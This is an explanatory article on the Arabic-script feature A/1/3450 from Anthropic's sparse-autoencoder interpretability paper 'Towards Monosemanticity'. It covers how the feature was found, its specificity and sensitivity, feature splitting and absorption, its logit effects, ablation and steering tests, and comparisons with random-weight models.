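# The Arabic script feature in Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity"

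## What feature A/1/3450 is and how it was found

Feature A/1/3450 is a pattern of neuron activity in a small language model that appears when the model processes Arabic script. It responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share the script, and while it is active the model assigns a higher probability to more text in that script. No single neuron in the model does this. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic presented the feature as their first worked example in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

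Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network by breaking it into parts and working out what each part does. This only works if each part makes sense on its own, and neurons often don't. The central claim of "Towards Monosemanticity" is that a sparse autoencoder finds parts that are easier to understand individually, which the paper calls features. Arabic script was a convenient test of this claim because a computer can recognise Arabic letters from their character codes. The researchers could therefore check what the feature does over millions of words instead of relying on their impression of a few dozen examples.

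### The model and its neurons

The model is a transformer, the design behind most large language models, with only one layer. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token it scores every possible next one. Each token has a vector of 128 numbers, called the residual stream. An attention block first adds information from earlier tokens to that vector. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then expands the 128 numbers into 512, one per neuron, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The model converts the 512 results back to 128 numbers, adds them to the residual stream, and computes its scores from the sum. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text dataset they chose over Anthropic's internal data so that other groups could reproduce the work.

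A one-layer model generates poor text, but it has advantages as a test bed. Training it on far more text than its size calls for takes little compute, and the researchers suspected that long training would give cleaner internal representations. It also probably has fewer features to find than a large model. The path from the MLP block to the output is almost entirely linear, so they could calculate directly how a feature shifts the model's predictions. They acknowledged that this linearity also makes the results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

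Labeling the neurons by hand fails, even though there are only 512, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic, hence the paper's title. An observer who sees that a polysemantic neuron is active learns little about what the model has picked up in the text.

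The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Storing features along nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, because each active feature looks like faint activity in many others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed when the benefit of storing more features outweighs this interference. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, since rare features seldom occur together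 and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of interference. A purely linear version of the network never did this. The experiment proves that superposition can happen in a setting where the experimenters knew the true features because they had created them. Superposition in real language models remains a hypothesis, though a well-supported one.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training models whose neurons each had a single meaning, going as far as models in which only one neuron was active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic, and a small calculation explains why. Take a network with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires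 for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Ordinary language-model training therefore favors polysemantic neurons even without superposition, so the group decided to leave the model as it was and untangle its activations afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, separates the neuron activations into features. It converts the 512 activations at one token into a short list of active features, and it is trained to reconstruct the original activations from that list.

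The first half is the encoder. Call the vector of neuron activations $\mathbf{x}$. The encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

In the run that produced the Arabic script feature, $\mathbf{f}$ has 4,096 entries, eight times the number of neurons, and each entry is the activation of one feature. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $\mathbf{b}_d$ from the neuron activations and compares the result with each feature's learned template, which is a row of the matrix $W_e$. A good match gives a large number. A second offset, $\mathbf{b}_e$, sets a threshold for each feature, and the ReLU turns any number below it into zero.

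The second half, the decoder, goes the other way:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's decoder vector, a unit vector whose 512 coefficients describe the feature in terms of neurons. The decoder multiplies each vector by its feature's activation and adds up the results. The encoder determines when A/1/3450 is active and how strongly, and the decoder vector is the feature's direction in the space of neurons.

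Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over the training data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The squared error penalises bad reconstructions. The L1 penalty is the sum of all the feature activations, so it pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts relative to the squared error. Without the penalty, the problem would have no useful answer, because 4,096 features can reproduce 512 numbers in infinitely many ways. With it, training favours solutions in which a few features account for each token. Fixing the length of the decoder vectors prevents the network from lowering the L1 penalty by rescaling its weights instead of becoming sparse, a problem that Bricken (2025) describes for sparse coding in general in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological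 Neural Networks*. Squared error also lacks the incentive from the one-neuron example, so the autoencoder is under less pressure to merge unrelated things into one feature.

Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful algorithms for this kind of decomposition. They chose a weaker one, an autoencoder with one linear step and a ReLU, partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a very strong algorithm might recover information that is present in the activations but that the language model can't use. Finding the best sparse decomposition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and the model certainly isn't solving that problem as it runs. The autoencoder is about as capable as the model's own MLP layer.

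To gather training data, the researchers ran the language model on 40 million passages from the Pile and recorded the neuron activations at 250 tokens in each, producing 10 billion vectors. They shuffled these and trained the autoencoder on batches of 8,192 for a million steps, using just over 8 billion vectors without repeating any. They found that more data made the features "subjectively 'sharper'". Some features stopped firing early in training, so at four points in the first 100,000 steps the researchers looked for these dead features and reset them towards inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features ended up dead and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers excluded both groups from their broader analyses, leaving 3,636 features.

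The autoencoder received only neuron activations, not the text, a list of languages or the model's predictions. People chose the label "Arabic script" afterwards by looking at the passages on which the feature fires, so the label is a hypothesis that needs testing. One test is whether the feature pushes the model's predictions towards Arabic script. This test is stronger because the autoencoder had no access to the predictions, so its training cannot have built in such an effect.

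The group had no single number for measuring whether the autoencoder had succeeded. They tried a measure based on information theory, but it did not track how interpretable the features looked. They relied instead on reconstruction error, counts of how often features fire, toy problems with known answers, and reading examples. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with autoencoders of up to 34 million features. In 2026 researchers still use the method widely but trust it less. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that an interpretable or useful feature need not be part of the model's own computation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders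 with some parts held at or near random values score almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests.

### The feature's name, and how the model reads Arabic

A/1/3450 is a feature that responds to Arabic script. In its label, "A" stands for the language model, "1" for the autoencoder run, and "3450" for the feature's position among that run's 4,096. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model, "B", from a different random starting point for comparison. Runs A/0 to A/5 share the same L1 setting and increase in size from 512 to 131,072 features. The researchers built a browser-based catalogue that lists, for every feature, the passages that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. Several features in run A/1 respond to Arabic script, and the paper concentrates on A/1/3450 because it is the most active of them.

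To follow the tests one also has to know what the model receives when it reads Arabic, which is often not whole letters. Take ث, the letter thāʾ. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives it the number 062B in hexadecimal, usually written U+062B. Computers commonly store such numbers in a format called UTF-8, which uses two bytes for characters in this range. In binary, 062B is 11000101011. UTF-8 places the first five digits after the marker 110 and the remaining six after the marker 10:

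| | First byte | Second byte |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 110 | 10 |
| Digits of the letter's number | 11000 | 101011 |
| Byte in binary | 11011000 | 10101011 |
| Byte in hexadecimal | `\xd8` | `\xab` |

The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, leaves these two bytes as separate tokens. It does the same with many other characters outside the Latin alphabet, although the most common ones each get a single token.

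The first byte does not identify the letter, because all 64 characters from U+0600 to U+063F begin with `\xd8` and the next 64 begin with `\xd9`. The basic Arabic alphabet lies within these two groups. After reading `\xd8`, the model has to predict which character is coming. Once it reads a second byte such as `\xab`, the letter is complete and the model must predict how the text continues, quite possibly with another `\xd8` or `\xd9`. A/1/3450 typically fires only on the token that completes a character, while a companion feature covers the first half.

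### What the researchers set out to show

Bricken and colleagues set themselves five claims to establish about the feature:

1. It is specific. When the feature is active, Arabic script is usually present.
2. It is sensitive. When Arabic script is present, the feature is usually active.
3. It has appropriate effects on the model's output.
4. It does not correspond to any one neuron.
5. It is universal, in the limited sense that the same method finds a similar feature in a different model.

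For the first three tests, "Towards Monosemanticity" uses a proxy, a score computed from the text alone that estimates how likely a token is to belong to Arabic script. The paper focuses most on specificity, the first test, because it exposes polysemantic units. For example, the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean would fail this test under any one of those labels, even if it fired reliably on that kind of text.

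They made the same case for three more features. One responds to DNA sequences written as long strings of A, T, C and G, another to Hebrew script, and the third to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. The paper calls all four examples "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Each concerns text that a short program can recognise from its characters, which is not true of most features. The researchers mention text about fantasy games, which no program that simple could recognise. They offer the four as an existence proof. Choosing favourable cases is fair for that purpose, since one convincing example is enough to show that such features occur. The paper separately uses interpretability ratings of a random sample to assess how many of the other features in the run are as clean.

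## When the feature fires: specificity and sensitivity to Arabic script

Specificity and sensitivity, the first two of the five claims, are what machine-learning papers usually call precision and recall. A feature can have one without the other. If it fired on only one Arabic word, it would be perfectly specific but would miss nearly all Arabic text. A feature that fired on every character outside the Latin alphabet would catch all Arabic text, but most of its activity would be on Russian, Chinese and other non-Arabic text. The researchers measured the feature's specificity and sensitivity against the proxy.

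### Building the proxy

For a string of text $s$, Bricken and colleagues define the proxy as

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)}$$

The score is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the dataset as a whole. "Towards Monosemanticity" uses a log-likelihood because features add to the model's logits, so training encourages their activations to track log-likelihoods.

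Estimating $P(s \mid \text{Arabic})$ directly would take a separate statistical model of Arabic text. Bayes' rule avoids this:

$$P(s \mid \text{Arabic}) = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The probability of the string cancels, and the two remaining quantities are easy to get. $P(\text{Arabic})$ is the share of Arabic script in a random sample of the dataset. $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ is 1 if every character in $s$ lies in a Unicode block for Arabic script, such as U+0600 to U+06FF or U+0750 to U+077F, and $10^{-10}$ otherwise.

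Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so this example uses $P(\text{Arabic}) = 0.0013$. A string of only Arabic letters scores $\ln(1/0.0013)$, or about 6.6. Adding a single space lowers the score to $\ln(10^{-10}/0.0013)$, or about −16.4.

The researchers score several strings that end at each token and keep the highest score. An Arabic letter that follows a space still scores 6.6, because the string can start after the space. The space always scores −16.4, because every string that ends there contains it. Under this proxy, spaces, full stops and line breaks inside an Arabic sentence therefore count as non-Arabic, and the feature firing on one of them counts as an error.

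Tokens that hold only part of a character need a different rule, because a lone byte has no Unicode block. The researchers sampled occurrences of each such token and used the fraction that belonged to Arabic script as $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$. The byte `\xd8` begins only Arabic characters, so it scores close to 6.6. A completing byte such as `\xab` appears in many scripts. If just 1% of its occurrences were Arabic, it would score about 2 wherever it appeared, which is too high inside a Hebrew letter and too low inside an Arabic one.

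### Specificity

Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of those on which A/1/3450 is active, about 620 times the base rate. The share is 25% at the weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, but three out of four of the weakest activations still fall on tokens that the proxy classes as non-Arabic. Bricken sets out the group's three explanations for these activations in full in the thesis.

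The apparent errors may come from the proxy rather than the feature. The thesis gives the example of a newline character on which the feature fires and which gets a low score only because it lies outside the Arabic blocks. Reading the text around each apparent error would help check this, as the researchers did for their DNA feature. In all but two of the disagreements they displayed, that feature was responding to real DNA that the proxy's strict rules had rejected, such as a sequence with a space in it. For the Hebrew feature, many of the apparent errors at strong activations were whitespace and punctuation. The proxy probably explains some of the Arabic feature's errors too, though nobody has published a count.

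Alternatively, weak activations may reflect the language model's uncertainty, which would be reasonable in a one-layer model that often receives letters split across two tokens. If the activation reflects the model's confidence that the text is in Arabic script, weak activations should be wrong fairly often, just as a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain should see three dry days out of four. The errors should fall on ambiguous tokens, such as bytes that could complete a character in several scripts. The share of Arabic should also rise with activation, and it does, but the other explanations predict this too, so the kind of text on which the errors fall is better evidence.

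Alternatively, the autoencoder may be too narrow. If the language model uses more features than the autoencoder has room for, the missing ones may show up as faint activity in many of the features it did learn. The Arabic feature's errors would then fall on text unrelated to Arabic, and a wider autoencoder should learn separate features for that text. This can be tested, because Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders up to 32 times as wide on the same model. They also found that weak activations fit the proposed label less well across a sample of other features. They suggest that a feature's learned direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would have a similar effect.

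All of these could be true at once. The researchers argue that the weak activations matter less in any case, because strong activations have a larger effect on the model's output. They therefore redrew the histogram with each token weighted by its activation, so that one token at 6 counts as much as twelve at 0.5. Most of the weighted total comes from Arabic script. This is good evidence about what the feature mainly does, but it doesn't explain the weak activations. Anyone using the feature to detect Arabic would have to ignore activations below some threshold.

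### Sensitivity

The paper doesn't give the percentage of Arabic tokens on which the feature fires. It gives a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the proxy, thresholded at zero, over 40 million tokens. This figure mixes specificity and sensitivity, and it also depends on how strong the activations are. It does, however, set a minimum for sensitivity. Let $y$ be 1 on tokens that the proxy counts as Arabic and 0 elsewhere, and let $f$ be the feature's activation. Because both are almost always zero, the correlation $r$ satisfies

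$$r^2 \approx \frac{E[fy]^2}{E[f^2]\,E[y]} \le \frac{P(f>0,\ y=1)}{P(y=1)} = P(f>0 \mid y=1)$$

where the middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The right-hand side is the sensitivity. With $r = 0.74$, the feature must be active on at least 55% or so of the tokens that the proxy counts as Arabic, and the true figure could be much higher.

Some of the misses are the first bytes of split letters, which the companion feature, A/1/3399, covers. The proxy counts these bytes as Arabic, so each one lowers the measured sensitivity. The feature also missed all five examples of the prefix ال ("al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the") in a random sample of tokens. A/1/3134, which is also specific to Arabic script, was active in exactly those five places. Another feature, A/1/1466, also responds to Arabic and related scripts.

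The other three worked examples have correlations both above and below 0.74, and the reasons differ:

| Text | Correlation with proxy | Main sources of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.8 | The proxy rejects sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover "al-" and the first bytes of letters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature fires on `\xd7`, the usual first byte of a Hebrew letter |
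| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

The low figure for base64 comes mostly from flaws in the proxy, so the table doesn't rank the features by quality. For the two scripts, much of the shortfall occurs because other features also respond to the same script.

### Why several features share Arabic script

When Bricken and colleagues trained wider autoencoders on the same language model, they found several narrow features where a smaller autoencoder had found one broad feature. They call this feature splitting, and base64 is their clearest case. The 512-feature autoencoder has one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every base64 token. The 4,096-feature autoencoder has three that together fire on about the same tokens. One fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary readable text.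 A separate feature for digits makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The token after a single digit therefore can't be a digit, and the model can use this to make a better prediction.

The narrow features in such a family have similar decoder vectors. The researchers conjecture that the language model contains a very fine-grained set of features, and that a small autoencoder summarises each cluster with one or two broad ones. If so, there is no single correct number of Arabic features, and the number found depends on the size of the autoencoder. The Arabic features also divide the text sensibly, according to what can come next. After `\xd8`, the model must predict a byte that completes the character. After "al-", it must predict the start of a noun or an adjective rather than a space. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later described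 these features as a complementary family that covers different cases of definite articles.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified a more troublesome variant, in which a specific feature absorbs a general one. In an autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, they found a feature that appeared to fire on every token starting with S. It did not fire on the token "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. When they ablated features to see which ones the model used to name the first letter of "short", the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. Ablating that feature had no significant effect once they had removed the part of it that pointed in the "starts with S" direction.

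The penalty on activations causes this absorption. Suppose that "Arabic script" and "al-" are two perpendicular directions of length 1 and that both are present at strength 1. Two separate features represent them with a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One feature pointing along their sum can reproduce the same neuron activations at strength $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore lowers its loss by switching off the general feature whenever the specific one fires. This works only if the specific thing always implies the general one, as "short" implies a first letter S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it absorbed the more general of the two. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder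 they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

Absorption could explain the "al-" gap. The prefix ال is always in Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, and a second Arabic feature fires exactly where the main one is silent. The next token after "al-" is also nearly always Arabic, so the general "Arabic script" signal would still be useful for prediction there. Absorption is a less natural explanation for the gap at the first bytes of letters. Predicting the byte that completes a letter is a different task from predicting a new letter, so a separate feature is to be expected.

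Ordinary feature splitting would look the same, however, so five examples can't show whether absorption has occurred. Similar decoder vectors wouldn't show it either, since split features have those too. The test that Chanin and colleagues used could be applied to this model. A researcher would train a simple linear classifier to recognise Arabic script from the neuron activations and confirm that it recognises "al-". They would then ablate A/1/3134 on "al-" tokens, with and without the part that lies along the classifier's direction, and see whether the model's prediction of Arabic script depends on that part. If it does, A/1/3134 has absorbed the general signal.

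### How common such gaps are

Later measurements suggest that gaps like this are widespread, although how serious they are depends on the question. Anthropic tested features that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers had another version of Claude rate 160,000 text snippets for relevance to topics such as neuroscience and transit infrastructure. The highlighted features failed to fire on most of the snippets that were clearly about their topic. The "brain sciences" feature, for example, missed a passage on what stops nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. Other features often fired on the missed snippets, but the researchers couldn't fully account for the topics even by combining many features.

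Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, got much higher scores with a different method. They showed a language model passages on which a feature fires, asked it to write similar ones, and counted how often the feature fired on the new text. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Of 1,347 features whose examples were easy to interpret, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't explain the misses, because human judges rated 79% of a sample of missed passages as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for passages on which the feature had fired. Tian and colleagues also found that plain ReLU autoencoders, the type behind A/1/3450, were among the least sensitive designs.

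The two studies differ so much largely because Anthropic tested features against a short label, while Tian and colleagues tested each feature against examples of its own firing. A/1/3450 might do very well on the second test. If it never fires on "al-", a model imitating those examples would have no basis for predicting that it fires there. The feature may be highly reliable at detecting something that "Arabic script" describes only approximately.

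### Script or language?

The label could also be wrong if the feature responds to language as well as script. The feature fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, and the proxy checks only the script, so we can't tell from the 81% and 98% figures whether it does. The obvious test is Arabic in Latin letters, such as "marhaba" for مرحبا ("hello"). The proxy scores this at −16.4, so if the feature fired on it, the researchers' method would count that as an error even though the word is Arabic.

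There are good reasons to expect that the feature does not fire on Arabic written in Latin letters. Arabic is a Semitic language, whereas Farsi and Urdu are Indo-European, so the script is the most obvious thing the three have in common. The feature also raises the probability of Arabic letters, which would make the model's predictions worse in the middle of Latin text. Work on larger models supports the same expectation. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted text from several scripts, including Perso-Arabic, into Latin letters. They compared the features most closely associated with each language before and after, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number found in either set. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. This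 held even in larger models that could translate the converted text reasonably well.

Converted text is unusual, though, and a model's training data may contain little of it. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, avoided this problem by using Serbian, which people normally write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A simple rule converts one script into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in script. In Gemma 3 27B, the average feature overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed and 0.50 when only the language changed, from Serbian to Russian in Cyrillic letters. Script therefore mattered less than language, the opposite of what the conversion experiment would suggest. Part of the difference comes from which features the two studies counted. Karne counted every feature active at the end of a sentence, while Verma and colleagues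 selected those that fire mainly on one language. A/1/3450 is more like the features Verma and colleagues selected.

A script feature is also likely because the neurons in the one-layer model come just before the output. In Karne's study, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts stayed high through most of the network and dropped sharply near the output, where the model has to choose characters. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports a similar trend for native and romanised versions of the same sentences. A simple classifier could barely tell them apart in early layers but did so almost perfectly in later ones.

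If A/1/3450 did not fire on romanised Arabic, the feature could be tracking script, or the model could be too small to recognise Arabic in Latin letters. A language with two native scripts, such as Malay, would give a clearer answer. People write Malay both in Latin letters and in Jawi, a script based on Arabic. A script feature should fire on the Jawi version and not on the Latin one, even if the model has learned almost no Malay. A feature for the Arabic, Farsi and Urdu languages should fire on neither.

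## What the feature does to the model's predictions

A feature could track Arabic script perfectly and still have no effect on what the model predicts. Arabic and English tokens enter the network as different vectors, so some trace of the script will reach the neurons even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. An autoencoder trained on those neurons might then learn a clean "Arabic script" feature that reflects the text in the Pile much more than how the model works.

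Bricken and colleagues address this worry by looking at the output end of the network, which played no part in the autoencoder's training. If the weights there did not use the feature's direction, its effect on the next-token prediction would look like noise. If the feature specifically makes Arabic tokens more likely, the model has learned to predict more Arabic when this direction is active.

### From activation to logits

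In a one-layer model, the researchers could calculate this effect almost exactly. When feature $i$ is active, it contributes its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, multiplied by its activation $f_i$, to the neuron activations. The model then processes those activations in four steps:

- The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ carries the neuron values into the 128 numbers of the residual stream, where feature $i$ contributes $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i W_{\text{down}}$.
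- Layer normalisation, which keeps the residual stream at a steady scale, subtracts the average of the 128 numbers from each of them. This step is linear, so a matrix $\pi$ can represent it exactly.
- Layer normalisation also rescales the numbers, dividing by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on everything in the stream, so this step is not linear. The researchers approximate it with a fixed diagonal matrix $L$.
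- The matrix $W_{\text{unembed}}$ converts the result into one logit per token in the vocabulary.

Multiplying these together gives the feature's logit weights:

$$\mathbf{w}_i = \mathbf{d}_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi\, L\, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

The result is a list with one number per token. Multiplying it by the feature's activation gives the approximate change in every logit.

The zero point of the weights in this list is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. It multiplies every exponential in the softmax (the function that turns logits into probabilities) by the same factor, which cancels. Bricken and colleagues therefore shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero. Most of the vocabulary has nothing to do with Arabic, so a positive weight means that the feature raises a token's logit relative to that of a typical unrelated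 token.

In a hypothetical case where the activation is 5 and a token's logit weight is 0.5, the feature raises the token's logit by 2.5, ignoring the rescaling by layer normalisation. The token's odds against a token with zero weight then grow by a factor of $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. At an activation of 0.5 they would grow by only 28%, so the feature's weak activations, which are often mistaken, do little harm.

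The effect on probabilities also depends on what they would be without the feature. Suppose the model would otherwise give Arabic tokens a combined probability of 30% and a full stop 5%. If every Arabic token has a weight of 0.5 and all other tokens have a weight of zero, an activation of 5 raises the combined Arabic probability to 84%. The full stop falls to about 1.1% even though its logit hasn't changed, because the probabilities must add up to one.

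### Which tokens the feature favours

Bricken and colleagues plotted a histogram of the logit weights of A/1/3450, leaving out extremely rare tokens. Nearly all the weights cluster around zero. A much smaller group lies far to the right, and these weights appear to belong to Arabic characters and tokens used to encode them, especially the bytes `\xd8` and `\xd9`.

The two groups of tokens are unusually well separated. In the same plot for the base64 feature, the two groups overlap because many base64 fragments also occur in ordinary text. For example, "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. If a model strongly raised the token's probability in one setting, it might make the token too likely in another. Arabic script rarely poses this problem, because a token is either used mostly in Arabic script or hardly ever used in it.

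A/1/3450 fires on the token that completes an Arabic letter. In a run of Arabic, the next token usually starts another letter, so `\xd8` and `\xd9`, which begin letters, are sensible predictions. After either byte, the companion feature A/1/3399 fires instead, until the next byte completes the letter and A/1/3450 fires again.

Bricken and colleagues found similar loops for other scripts. The Tamil letter ண, for example, is split into two tokens, `\xe0\xae` and `\xa3`, and the model alternates between a feature for the opening token and one for the closing token. In Chinese, common characters have their own tokens and others are split. One feature fires on both whole characters and closing tokens, because the same tokens can follow either. The researchers compare these loops to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. The features in a loop are not directly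 connected. One feature makes a token more likely, and that token, if it appears, activates the next feature. The model learned each feature by predicting real text, in which the tokens already alternate this way.

### Removing the feature and forcing it on

Logit weights can overstate a feature's effect on the model's predictions, and "Towards Monosemanticity" gives three possible reasons. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations. The feature might fire only where the rest of the model makes Arabic tokens extremely unlikely, and a twelvefold increase in a one-in-a-million probability is still negligible. Or the fixed matrix $L$ might poorly approximate layer normalisation, which depends on everything in the residual stream, including the feature's own contribution.

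The researchers measured the feature's effect on the model's predictions by ablating it. They ran the model on a passage up to the MLP neurons, used the autoencoder to compute the feature's activation $f$ at each token, and replaced the neuron activations $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} - f\mathbf{d}$. They then ran the rest of the model and recorded how the probability of each actual next token changed. This leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Nothing after the MLP layer moves information between positions, so removing the feature at one token can affect only the prediction of the next token.

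In one short passage, the feature was active on every token. Ablating it made every Arabic token less likely and the full stop more likely. Ablation had similar but smaller effects in passages where the activation was about half as strong. The only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. This is expected from the calculation above, because a feature that makes Arabic letters more likely will worsen the prediction whenever a sentence ends.

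Ablation addresses all three concerns because it uses real activations, the rest of the model's predictions and the actual layer normalisation. However, it is not fully independent of the logit weights. In a one-layer model, those weights and the activation nearly determine the result, so ablation mainly confirms that the approximation is good. The paper shows the effect on example passages but gives no average over a large sample of text.

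A comparison with other features would make the test stronger. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) ran one in two much larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose features whose top tokens formed a coherent group and paired each with a control feature that had no such group but fired at the same position and had a matching norm. Removing the coherent feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the control did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. Logit weights can therefore predict real effects even in deep models. But only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met the criteria for a coherent group, and that share depends on the thresholds chosen. Many features have no effect that a list of tokens would describe, so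 A/1/3450 is an easy case in this respect too.

Bricken and colleagues also tried the reverse. They gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has an obvious continuation, and pinned A/1/3450 at its highest observed value. The model produced Arabic text instead. Bricken reports in the thesis that activating the base64 feature likewise made the model produce base64.

Pinning shows that the feature is enough to redirect the model even when nothing in the prompt suggests Arabic. The test is artificial, though, because the feature is very unlikely to reach its maximum in a list of numbers. Other parts of the model also contribute to the resulting text. A/1/3450 favours the first bytes of letters, so the rest of the model has to supply a suitable second byte after each `\xd8`. Once the text contains a few Arabic letters, the model's other Arabic features can respond to them as they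 would to any Arabic text.

The two experiments show that the model's output depends on the direction of A/1/3450 in the way we would expect from its label. Neither shows that the feature is a natural unit of the model's computation, because a direction halfway between it and another Arabic feature would probably also hurt Arabic predictions when removed and produce Arabic when pinned.

### Readable features in random models

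Autoencoders can find readable features even in networks that have learned nothing, so a readable feature may not reflect anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their trained model, which preserved the values but destroyed their arrangement, and training an autoencoder on the result. Many of the features it found fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as code, and the researchers could make little sense of them.

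They then scored the features automatically by having Anthropic's model Claude write an explanation of each feature from examples and use it to predict the feature's activations on new text. The features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the trained one. The single-token features caused this, because a rule like "fires on the word 'file'" is easy to state and apply. Among the remaining features, those from the trained model scored higher, and those from the shuffled model scored about the same as polysemantic neurons.

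A second test used the logit weights. Claude received the same explanation and 100 tokens, half from the feature's highest logit weights and half chosen at random, and judged which ones could plausibly come next. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled model's. A random network's neurons can carry patterns from the text, but its output weights are not fitted to those patterns.

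Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the first problem persists in larger models. They trained autoencoders on public Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They then scored each feature by using a language model to judge, from an explanation of the feature, whether it had fired on marked tokens. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially at the larger sizes. When they instead gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, the scores fell to near chance. The readable features in random models therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector, which fits the finding that these features tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In trained models,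 features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores can't establish that autoencoders find anything beyond what is in a random model. They cite "Towards Monosemanticity" as a case in which automated scores did separate a trained model from a random one. According to that paper's appendix, this is true of the scores based on logit weights but not of the median score based on activations.

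These results make A/1/3450's effect on the output more important as evidence. The feature fires on many different Arabic tokens, so it isn't a trivial single-token feature, but a readable activation pattern is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2023. The group of Arabic tokens at the far right of the histogram is stronger evidence, because shuffling the model's weights would scatter the group.

### Interference weights

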